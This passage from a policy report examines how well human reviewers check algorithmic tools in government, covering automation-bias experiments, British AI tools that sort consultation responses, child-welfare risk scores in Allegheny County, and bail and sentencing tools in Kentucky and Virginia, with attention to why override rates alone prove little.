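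Participants had stated their preferences before they saw any applicants, and those preferences affected their choices to the same extent with either AI or with no AI. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that an AI encourages people to act on their prejudices. The paper's stronger conclusion is that participants overrode the fair AI to favour the candidates they preferred, but the measurements support only the claim that people kept their preferences and continued to act on them.

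The payments also affect how far the result applies to government, because they gave participants a reason to follow accurate advice even if it discriminated. A caseworker gets no such bonus and has a legal duty to treat people equally, though she may have a target for recovering overpayments. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants saw their role as representing their employer's view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Officials might well feel the same about their department.

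### Why the results seem to disagree

These experiments measure different failures. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and biased reliance is following advice more readily in decisions about some people than about others. The results can therefore look contradictory, since some participants relied on the advice and others mostly ignored it.

An invented example shows why an agency needs to measure all of them. Suppose the benefits office's model flags 100 claims, 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. Ten of the wrong flags are for claimants with foreign surnames and ten are for claimants with local ones. Three caseworkers each review the same 100 claims.

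| What the caseworker does | Wrong flags confirmed | Correct flags cleared | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms every flag | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Clears 30 flags at random | 14 on average | 24 on average | 38 |
| Clears wrong flags only for local surnames | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The caseworker who clears flags at random seems the most independent but makes nearly twice as many mistakes as the one who confirms every flag. A manager who looked only at accuracy would hold up the caseworker with the fewest mistakes as an example, even though that caseworker leaves all ten people with foreign surnames facing a wrong cut.

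The bail participants under-relied on the score overall, but it raised their estimates more for Black defendants. The professionals in Italy and Germany under-relied on advice that would have earned them more, yet their choices still shifted towards its bias. The Dutch participants rejected a score they had been told was 95% accurate, but the scenario had no right answer, so nobody can say whether they were right to reject it.

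The result also depends on where the contrary evidence is. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of automation bias, in which people follow a system without consulting evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. A caseworker shows the weak form by confirming the flag without opening the restaurant worker's payslips, and the strong form by confirming it after reading them.

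Alon-Barkat and Busuioc put the score and the written evaluation together in one small table, so participants had almost no chance to show the weak form of automation bias. In a real office, the contrary evidence may be on page 14 of a scanned file. Research reviewed by Jovchevski and colleagues suggests that when information is harder to obtain, attention and effort matter more and beliefs about the machine's authority matter less.

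Experience with the system is another likely cause. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that pilots work every day with automation that is usually reliable, while their own participants had little or no experience of such scores, or had just seen one fail in public. They expect deference to grow as officials get used to systems that mostly work.

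### Tests of remedies

One remedy is to improve the advice. This partly worked in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, where the fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The warning about discrimination did not make people rely less on the generic AI than on the fair one. The screen also showed how much each characteristic had raised or lowered an applicant's grade, including points added for being a man. Both versions displayed these explanations, so the experiment can't isolate their effect, but reviewers did not resist the bias even though they could see it.

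Elsewhere, explanations have sometimes backfired and automation bias has persisted after training, as Green found. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford University analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the output. For the restaurant worker's claim, the line "declared income differs from employer's report in five of six months" might help, because a caseworker can check it against the payslips in a minute, but a list of 40 weighted factors probably would not.

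Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi in which members of the public predicted reoffending. Participants did not significantly change their decisions in response to an algorithm's prediction, even when the researchers told them how accurate it was or paid them for correct answers. This suggests that feedback and payment can fail to correct under-reliance on algorithms, but it doesn't show whether feedback would make people better at catching errors.

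Asking people to decide before they see the advice has more support. Green cites *To Trust or to Think*, which found experimentally that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce over-reliance. These are features that make people think before they accept a recommendation, for instance by asking for their own answer first. In the bail experiment, however, 58 participants said they formed their own judgement and then took the score into account, 79 said they started from the score, and the two groups were equally accurate. This is a weak test of hiding the score, because participants chose their own methods and the score was on the screen from the beginning.

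Jovchevski and colleagues propose slowing reviewers down with two tools, reflection machines and defeaters, meant to make them think critically about a recommendation before they accept it. They expect the tools to reduce automation bias but present them as design proposals. They also cite findings that the bias is stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the user's analysis. The benefits office could apply this by showing caseworkers the mismatch between two income records without the words "recommend cut".

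The case for seeded errors, such as the fictional weapons in airport X-ray images, is less direct. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's advice had been right. Caseworkers would learn this within minutes if they were given old claims with known answers. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Neither source measured whether such feedback improves decisions.

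### Caseload, sanctions and habit

Short experiments can't show whether a caseworker will grow more trusting of a model as it proves right, more sceptical after a few bad mistakes, or tired. The median participant in the 2019 bail experiment took 12 minutes to assess 25 defendants and complete the surveys. The professionals in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices, and each Dutch participant made one. A caseworker who handles eighty claims a day handles about 16,000 in a working year of 200 days.

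In an opinion article, the social psychologist Spatola reports from his own research that people who received direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more over time than people whose AI supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave incorrect guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article gives no sample sizes or details of the task, so the results are a reason to run longer tests more than a firm finding. They are still worrying for agencies buying language models, which commonly provide a finished answer.

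Caseload affects how people review decisions as well as how they feel about the work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science checked how OpenAI's language model o4-mini had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants felt better about approaches such as learning the model's weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. These small design workshops measured what participants thought of each method, not how many errors it caught. Like uncertainty sampling, concentrating on borderline grades would also miss mistakes the model made with confidence.

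Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a mistake made under an unreasonable workload shouldn't count as automation bias. If a caseworker has no time to open a claimant's payslips, her error comes from the staffing plan, and training her to be more sceptical won't fix it. This matters for accountability because calling the error automation bias blames the reviewer for a workload that a manager set.

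Sanctions could make officials either more or less likely to defer to an algorithm than the participants in these experiments, who risked at most a small bonus and had no supervisor who might ask why they had departed from the score. An official may confirm more flags if she expects trouble for overriding them, but may read the file more carefully if she expects a tribunal to review her decisions.

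Participants in these experiments also saw the defendants, teachers and applicants only as profiles on a screen. In the benefits office, the restaurant worker can phone, send her payslips and explain her shifts. A caseworker who has spoken to her may treat a score of 0.9 differently from one who has seen only the score.

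## Government evaluations of AI tools that sort consultation responses

Two British government teams have tested AI on a task that officials already do: sorting public responses to consultations. The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built a tool called Consult. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT). Both teams published evaluations in 2025 and concluded that their tool does about as well as people. The strength of the evidence for that conclusion depends on whether the people had already seen the tool's answer.

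### How the tools sort responses

Analysts usually read a sample of responses, agree on a list of themes, and then read every response and record which themes it mentions. Both tools use language models to draft the list and to match responses to themes, and officials revise the list in between.

According to the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), CAT first goes through the responses several times, shuffling them each time, extracting themes in batches, and then merging duplicates. It also lists "golden insights", points that only a few people made but that may matter for policy. Officials read a random sample of responses and remove, reword, merge, split or add themes. Finally, several language models compare every response with the revised list, and CAT assigns a theme only if most of them agree.

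Consult works in a similar way. In a May 2025 transparency record, DSIT explains that the tool first classifies each response as for or against the proposal. It then extracts topics, merges them and rewrites them in neutral language. After officials approve the list, Consult assigns topics to each response and gives a reason for each choice.

A mistake in the list of themes has wider effects than a mistake in assigning one response. If Consult misreads one person's comment about cost, the count for cost is off by one, but if the list has no theme for cost, no comments about it can be counted as such.

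### CAT's blind and non-blind results

The Department for Transport tested both steps in two ways. In its blind evaluation, people analysed the responses without seeing CAT's output. In its live pilots, officials started from CAT's output and changed whatever they disagreed with, and the department treated their amended version as correct.

| | Blind evaluation | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding themes** | 11 questions | 32 questions |
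| Recall | 75% | 90% |
| Precision | 50% | 91% |
| **Assigning themes** | 9,098 responses | 720 responses |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Anchoring could explain this gap, and the precision figures for assigning themes are consistent with that. In the blind evaluation, people had not chosen an average of 29% of the themes CAT assigned to a response. In the pilots, reviewers rejected only about 4%.

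But the questions and data also differed, so the gap does not measure anchoring. Eight of the 11 blind questions came from research datasets in which paid online workers wrote the responses and did most of the labelling. The pilot assignments came from six questions about booking driving tests and one survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine. The department had also upgraded its models before the driving test consultation.

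In the blind evaluation, a language model decided whether themes matched, while in the pilots the department judged this by counting officials' edits. The blind scores may also be slightly too high, because the team used those datasets repeatedly while developing CAT and acknowledges that it may have indirectly fitted the tool to them.

The department also used kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, to compare how well CAT agreed with people and how well people agreed with each other. On one transport strategy question, which government researchers labelled blind, two researchers scored 0.77 with each other and CAT scored 0.60. On the Kharkiv question, where CAT's score came from a review of its own answers, two people scored 0.75 with each other and CAT scored 0.92.

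Each of those comparisons covers only 50 responses, so they are suggestive at most. On the eight research questions, CAT agreed with the paid workers slightly better than they agreed with each other, but agreement among the workers was only 0.34 to 0.54. The claim that CAT performs comparably to human experts rests largely on comparisons with people who were not experts. CAT did worse in the one blind comparison with the department's own researchers.

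The department also reports that CAT's decisions matched people's over 92% of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds because most responses mention only a few themes. If a list has 20 themes and a response mentions two, a tool that assigned no themes would still be correct on 18 of the 20, or 90%.

Neither evaluation tested how well CAT works when officials review its list of themes. The blind evaluation left out this review, and in the pilots nobody drew up a separate list to compare with the officials' final version. The department says that with human review the chance of finding every main theme "approaches 100%", but it hasn't tested this. It could test it by giving all reviewers the same responses and randomly choosing which reviewers see CAT's output.

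### Consult and the disability benefits consultation

In 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consulted on changes to health and disability benefits, and wanted evidence about the AI tool Consult before deciding whether to use it on every response. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to 17 questions. In the first phase, two people separately reviewed Consult's output for each of 1,000 responses per question. In the second phase, one person reviewed its output for each of up to 5,000 responses per question.

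Reviewers in the second phase left Consult's answer unchanged for 73% of responses, and its F1 score against them was 0.816. In the first phase, the two reviewers chose identical themes for 65% of responses, and the F1 score between them was 0.710. The Incubator concludes that Consult's answers matched the reviewers' answers more closely than the reviewers' answers matched each other.

The design made that result likely, because every reviewer started from Consult's answer. If two reviewers each changed 27 out of 100 answers at random, and never made the same change, each would still agree with Consult on 73, but they would agree with each other on only about 53 on average. This gap would appear even though their edits had nothing to do with which answers were right. The two real scores also came from different phases, and experts gave further feedback on the themes in between.

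One set of responses shows that the reviewers could depart a long way from what was on the screen. These responses came through a campaign website and were mostly about Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. In the first phase, Consult's F1 scores against the two reviewers were about 0.46 and 0.42, slightly below the reviewers' score of 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, with one reviewer and fewer responses, Consult's score rose to about 0.86. The Incubator found the results encouraging but did not explain why the score almost doubled.

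An earlier test seems closer to a blind comparison. Two policy advisers each labelled 600 responses from a past consultation, and a senior adviser's answers counted as correct. DSIT reports that Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers. The advisers made procedural errors, such as skipping a response, in 29 of 1,200 cases, and Consult made none. The test used an early version of Consult, so the DWP version may well have been better.

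The Incubator found that Consult was almost equally accurate for people who reported a disability or health condition (F1 of 0.819) and those who did not (0.815). Anchoring limits this finding too, because an error that reviewers overlooked would not affect either score. The Department for Transport checked CAT for bias using blind data and found only small differences between groups, but the respondents were all paid online workers, and only 11 were 70 or over.

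### Results from Scotland and the Water Commission

The first live evaluation of Consult used a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six officials divided the responses between them, so each response had one reviewer, who saw Consult's answer first. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the officials left Consult's answers unchanged for 60% of responses, and that its F1 score was 0.76.

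Four officials had revised the themes beforehand and found it hard work. They asked for ten example responses per theme instead of three, and worried about getting the list exactly right because they couldn't edit it after signing it off. Some of their changes clearly helped, such as splitting a theme covering "all protected characteristics" into one for each characteristic, so that the final count could separate comments about age from those about disability, for example.

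Even so, the list of themes was incomplete. Reviewers added the label "Other" to 14% of responses. They later felt that Consult's original long list had covered most of the missing themes, and that they should have trusted the tool's suggestions more. In about a third of these cases, the reviewer also removed Consult's label "No reason given", disagreeing that the respondent had given no clear reason for their view. Reviewers also used "Other" for general negative comments and sometimes by mistake, so the label didn't always mean a theme was missing.

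Makinson and colleagues say that the reviewers' changes had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked, but in their own example the changes altered which theme was most common. On that question, Consult counted 318 responses for theme A and 277 for theme B. After review, A had 250 and B had 329, though the same three themes stayed at the top. On two other questions, one theme moved five places.

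The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water sector in England and Wales, used Consult on a call for evidence with more than 50,000 responses. According to the Incubator's *Insights* page, reviewers left 64% to 69% of Consult's answers unchanged. The Department for Transport, which cites this evaluation alongside its own, gives the F1 scores as 0.79 and 0.82. In an interim summary, the Commission told the public that the test had found a high level of alignment between Consult's analysis and human analysis.

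*Insights* also reports that at least one reviewer chose exactly the same themes as Consult for 83% of responses. This measure is generous because only one reviewer has to match Consult. If 64% and 69% are the figures for two reviewers of the same responses, both chose exactly the same themes as Consult for only about half of the responses (64 + 69 − 83 = 50).

An archived copy of *Insights* from July 2026 lists no evaluation of Consult after September 2025. It includes a May 2026 evaluation of Extract, a tool that turns planning documents into digital records. The Incubator concluded that Extract was unsuitable for full automation and that users had to review and correct its output.

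### Review time as evidence

The median review took 19 seconds in the DWP evaluation and 23 seconds in Scotland. Reviews this fast could mean that the tool makes checking easy or that people check carelessly, and the times alone can't show which.

The DWP reviews that took 10 to 20 seconds were of responses averaging 33 words, and those that took more than a minute were of responses averaging 70 words. The fastest group in McDonald and colleagues' study of government records read 260 words a minute, or 33 words in about eight seconds. Reviewers who took 10 to 20 seconds had time to read the response, but not much time to compare it with a list of perhaps a dozen themes.

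DWP reviewers made an average of 0.40 changes to the themes even in reviews of under five seconds, so the quickest reviewers were not simply clicking through. In Scotland the equivalent figure was 0.07, which could mean that Consult did well on very short answers or that officials skimmed them. The recorded times are approximate because the Incubator measured the time between opening one response and opening the next.

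The Incubator would have had better evidence if it had deliberately attached wrong themes to a few hundred responses and counted how many the reviewers corrected.

### How many responses officials should read

In the pilots, CAT's users had to decide how many responses to read before approving the themes. The Department for Transport built a calculator to help them. The department simulated 200,000 consultations with different numbers of responses and themes, and recorded whether a random sample of each contained at least 95% of the themes. It then used logistic regression, a standard way of estimating probabilities, to work out how many responses officials need to read to be about 95% confident of seeing the main themes.

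In the department's example, a consultation has 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, each of which appears in at least 5% of responses. The calculator recommends reading 120. A simple formula gives a similar answer. If a share s of people raise a theme, the chance that it is absent from a random sample of n responses is roughly:

(1 − s)ⁿ

The chance that a random sample of 120 contains no mention of a theme raised by 5% of people is 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.2%. With 15 such themes, the chance that at least one is absent is about 3%.

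The sample is much less reliable for rarer concerns. If 1% of people raise a point, or 50 people in the consultation, there is a 30% chance (0.99¹²⁰) that none of the 120 sampled responses mentions it. CAT's search for golden insights is meant to find such points, but a sample this small cannot reliably show whether it has found them.

The calculation also assumes that officials need to see a theme only once to recognise that CAT has missed it, which may not be true. The department therefore treats the number as a starting point and tells officials who find missing themes to keep reading until nothing new appears. Users reported that reading 100 responses and revising the themes took 160 minutes on average, so a sample of 120 would take a little over three hours per question.

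Because the sample is random, it can include responses that CAT confidently misunderstood.

### Why CAT's users can skip checking assignments

The department first tried combining language models with older machine learning. A language model split responses into separate points, an older statistical method grouped similar points, and a language model named each group. The best combination had a recall of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.77 for finding themes.

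The department reports that language models alone performed as well as the blends or better, with more consistent recall. They were also easier to extend and likely to improve as companies released new models. But the department's table of results for the blends has no row for language models alone. Readers can't use CAT's blind recall of 0.75 for the comparison, because the department does not say that it tested the blends on the same data.

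The department also hoped to use the model's confidence to flag doubtful assignments, but the model was nearly certain about every assignment tested, including ones that reviewers considered wrong. Uncertainty sampling would therefore have had almost no basis for choosing which responses people should review. The department suggests flagging responses on which CAT's language models disagree, but Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions found many errors on which every version of a model agreed.

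For now, CAT gives officials a confidence interval for how common each theme is. It draws 1,000 random samples from the responses it has labelled and recalculates the theme's share in each. The interval shows how much the share might vary if a different but similar group of people had responded. It does not account for wrong labels. If CAT attached a theme to 500 responses that never mentioned it, the samples would include those errors and the interval could still be narrow.

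The department cites those intervals and CAT's accuracy in the evaluations as reasons for making checks on individual assignments optional. It also points out that people choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the exact percentage who raise a theme is weak evidence of public opinion. In its guidance, the department prefers phrases such as "a dominant view" to precise figures. It would rather have officials spend their time revising themes and reading responses to find quotations for the final report.

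This is a sensible use of staff time if the aim is to learn which arguments people made, but it limits what the department can claim about oversight. People review CAT's list of themes, but they don't review how it assigns those themes to responses unless a team chooses to add that check. A web page for the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* nevertheless describes the whole system as having "robust human oversight".

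DSIT made a stronger promise about Consult, saying in a press release that officials "will always review" the themes and how responses are sorted into them, using a dashboard they can filter and search. Officials could keep that promise by browsing the dashboard, without checking any particular person's response. The Scottish reviewers wanted to stop checking every response but were not ready to trust the tool without any checks.

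### What a respondent can see and correct

The public can learn a good deal about these tools in general. Both teams published accuracy figures, including some unflattering ones, and the Incubator has published the code for Consult. Researchers can examine how Consult assigns themes and question how the Incubator tested it.

A respondent can learn much less about her own case. Suppose a disabled woman tells the DWP that losing her benefit would force her to give up work, and Consult files this under "financial hardship" but not "employment". She can learn from the published F1 score how often such mistakes happen, but not that one happened to her. If she had the technical skill, she could run the public code on her response, but the result might differ from the label in the department's records.

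Officials can correct that label, but neither team describes a way for her to see it or ask for a correction. DSIT says there is no appeals process because Consult makes no decisions, and it leaves departments to handle complaints under their usual rules. The label affects whether a minister sees her counted among the people worried about employment, although it does not decide her benefit.

An official may still read a person's response even when a department uses AI to sort responses. In the *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* (2025), which summarises about 800 responses, DSIT says it read every response in full as well as using Consult. Reading every response gives respondents an assurance that an accuracy score cannot, but it becomes expensive when a consultation attracts 100,000 responses. In its transparency record, DSIT acknowledges unresolved legal concerns about using AI while ensuring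 that officials properly read and consider every response.

Departments could give respondents more control without reading every response twice. Consult already produces a reason for each theme it assigns, so a department could send respondents their themes with the reasons and let them report mistakes. Officials would still have to settle disputes, since a campaign group might press for its favourite theme, but they would hear from the people who know best what the responses meant.

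## What happens to human review in live government systems

Consult and CAT only sort opinions. Other government systems help officials decide whether to investigate a family, keep a defendant in jail before trial or demand money back from a benefit claimant. Researchers have studied some of these systems using records of thousands of past decisions. For others, the best account is an official inquiry into how the system harmed people.

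### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county began showing risk scores to the staff who take calls about possible child abuse and decide whether to investigate. Two models use county records to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the child again. The screen shows the highest prediction for any child in the family, on a scale from 1 to 20. If the removal score is 18 or more, a "mandatory" label also appears, but staff can still close the case without an investigation if a supervisor agrees.

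After the launch, a fault made some database searches return zeros, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their study covers 11,802 referrals in which staff had a real choice.

| Referrals | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 shown, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
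| Score of 11 to 15 shown, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" label shown | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label shown by mistake | 57% |

Staff investigated families whose scores were too low about twice as often as other families with similar scores. If they had simply followed the scores on the screen, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate. They seem to have had good reasons, since the agency offered services after the investigations to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

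Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They still investigated 57% of the families mistakenly labeled "mandatory". Below the top band of scores, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with accurate ones. Review therefore did more for children whose danger the software had missed than for parents facing unnecessary investigations.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff caught as many errors as they did because they heard the calls themselves and could open the county's records, which were correct even when the scoring software returned zeros. Staff had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so the study can't show whether recruits who have always had a score would do as well. The screen gave no reasons for the score. Listing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have discouraged staff from opening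 the original records.

The study is limited because many of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong, and the researchers couldn't vary the working conditions to see which ones mattered. Some recalculated scores also used details that had changed since the call, such as who the suspected abuser was. In those cases staff may appear to have spotted a wrong score when the score was reasonable on the day, although the researchers think these changes mattered less than the zeros.

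Staff corrected for the fault one family at a time, apparently without realising that the software was broken. This case fits Gaube and colleagues' distinction between real-time and systemic oversight. A manager who had compared the files might have noticed that staff kept investigating families with low scores and finding problems.

### Race and child welfare investigations

Even accurate corrections could favour some families over others. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions of Allegheny County's staff with those the tool would have made alone.

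| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The researchers conclude that staff reduced the racial disparity in the algorithm. The disparity was smaller than it would have been with the tool alone, but almost the same as before the tool was introduced. Review seems to have stopped automation from making the disparity much worse, without reducing the disparity that already existed.

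The simulation assumes that the county would investigate every child the tool labelled high-risk. That would be 58% of all children, more than staff investigated, and a stricter cut-off would have produced a different gap. The "mandatory" label applied to only 26% of children, with a gap of 11.7 points. So a cut-off that selected as many children as staff investigated would probably still have left a wider gap than theirs.

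Outside researchers can check an agency's system only as well as its records allow, and errors in a county's records led the same team to withdraw a claim about accuracy. Their first analysis found that the tool alone would have been right about 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for staff using it. In April 2022 the county told them that the identification numbers in their data contained errors, and sent a new dataset. In the new data, the tool's accuracy fell to 48.4% and the staff's rose to 50.4%, and the researchers no longer think the data can show which is more accurate.

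Even with better records, the later outcome would be a poor test of the original prediction, because an investigation can change what happens to a child. Staff also think they should be predicting something other than the tool's targets. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging them by those targets to scoring players at a game they aren't playing.

*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to an algorithm reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. The paper suggests that a low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-scoring children instead of relying on a stereotype. The workers said they wanted greater equality, and the result may not hold in agencies with a different culture or training.

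### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In bail decisions, the reviewer is a judge with full legal authority to depart from the tool. Even so, Kentucky's experience shows how much the wording of a tool's output can matter.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reprints the 12 questions that Kentucky used from March 2011 to score defendants' risk. A defendant with a pending case (7 points), a previous misdemeanour conviction (2), a history of drug abuse (2) and no settled local address (2) scored 13, which counted as moderate risk. If the same defendant also had no verified means of support, one more point made the rating high-risk. Judges saw only the risk category, not the score.

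In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. About 90% of cases fell into those categories, but judges had been forgoing money bail in only 32% of cases. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, for which the law made no recommendation. The policy raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail by 15 percentage points, from a baseline of 31%. Judges still set money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

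The method of calculating risk had not changed. But the law required judges to consider the risk category, which some may have ignored before, so part of the increase could come from new information. Albright estimates that judges had already used the category in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off.

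Albright argues that the recommendation gave judges someone else to blame, since they could point to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. The data fit this explanation but do not measure what judges were thinking. If the explanation is right, this is the reverse of Elish's "moral crumple zone", because the recommendation absorbs blame that might otherwise fall on the judge.

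Without such cover, judges have a reason to be harsh. As McKay points out, people can see that a release was a mistake when something goes wrong, but nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. In 2018, Kentucky defendant Keith White couldn't pay $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Most of this difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Once Albright allowed each judge to respond differently, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. A defendant who compared her treatment with that of other people before the same judge might find nothing wrong, even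 though the policy had widened the racial gap across the state.

Judges' political concerns could explain this, but so could other features of the places where they work. The link between a judge's caseload and response was no longer statistically significant when Albright controlled for whether the county was rural.

Kentucky has also tried removing the judge from some decisions by automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) reports that this cut total time in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, while the estimated rise in new arrests was small enough to be chance. Review is most useful to a defendant before a harsh decision. If the policy is to release low-risk people, waiting for a judge's approval may only delay or prevent their release.

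### When judges have other aims

Officials sometimes depart from a tool's advice for reasons other than correcting its prediction. In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent offences out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the scores influenced judges. Defendants who just qualified for an alternative to custody were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed out. But judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended one.

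Judges departed from the tool's recommendations most systematically for young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so the tool gave young people high scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Introducing the tool raised the chance of custody for young defendants by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In simulations where judges always followed the tool, the relative increase was 15 points. An analyst who counted these departures as prediction errors would miss that judges were also deciding how much blame a young person deserved.

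Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across the state. But disparities grew in the courts that responded to it most, partly because judges exercised their discretion more leniently towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

The tool did not clearly achieve its aims either. The version of Stevenson and Doleac's study published in 2024 found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Anyone reviewing Virginia's override rate would need to know whether each departure reflected mercy, doubts about the score or race.

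### Why an override rate proves little

A low override rate doesn't prove that human review is bad, though two European examples could easily be read that way. Advisers in Poland's job centres changed fewer than 1% of the categories that software assigned to unemployed people, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Spanish police followed VioGén, their domestic violence software, in 95% of cases.

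The Polish figure looks bad mainly because the EDPS reported that some managers obstructed overrides. Without that report, readers might take the same figure as evidence of an excellent tool. The advisers also had no control over the programme's legal problem. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that the rules on the data used for profiling belonged in an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation, and the government ended the programme the following year.

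VioGén's 95% rate also depends on its rules, which let officers raise the level of risk but not lower it. The 95% therefore includes cases in which the officer agreed with the system and any in which she thought it had overstated the danger. It also includes cases in which both the system and the officer underestimated a woman's risk. Those cases matter most to the women, because the assessed risk determines how much police protection they receive.

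An override rate can have at least four explanations.

| | Review works well | Review works badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Few overrides** | The tool is accurate and reviewers catch its rare errors | Reviewers confirm whatever the tool recommends |
| **Many overrides** | The tool is poor and reviewers correct it | Reviewers reject good advice because of prejudice, habit or irrelevant facts |

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found evidence of this problem among bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Judges saw a report with scores for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. They often overrode it. The researchers wanted to know whether those overrides improved on the algorithm, which they measured as follows:

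Effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Misconduct means missing court or being arrested again, and the rate covers only the people released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of the 80 commit misconduct, a rate of 20%. If the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest scores and 12 had committed misconduct, its rate would be 15%, and the judge's choices would have added five percentage points. Holding the number of releases constant prevents a strict judge from looking skilful just because she releases few people.

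Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The court assigned defendants to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar people. This let the researchers estimate the missing outcomes from those of defendants whom lenient judges released. Without these estimates, the records would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

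On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than choosing at random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

An override log would not have shown which of these judges were better, because the better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent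 crime while on release.

These findings come from a working paper about one city, and arrests depend partly on where police patrol. Still, they help explain why the Allegheny study's results differ from those of the more discouraging experiments on algorithmic advice. An average across reviewers can hide a few people who improve decisions a great deal. If an agency gave every reviewer more freedom to override the algorithm, those few would improve more decisions, but many others would make more errors.

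### Data that would make override rates useful

The benefits office in the earlier examples could learn much more by collecting a few other things alongside its override rate.

| Further data | What the office could learn |
|---|---|
| Blind checks of a random sample, including claims that no caseworker overrode | How many errors the tool makes and how many caseworkers miss |
| Final outcomes, with claims assigned to caseworkers at random | Whose overrides improve decisions |
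| Overrides by group of claimants at the same score | Whether caseworkers treat similar people differently |
| Time spent, records opened and override requests that managers refused | Whether caseworkers had a real chance to disagree |
| A short reason for each override | Whether they disputed the prediction or the policy |

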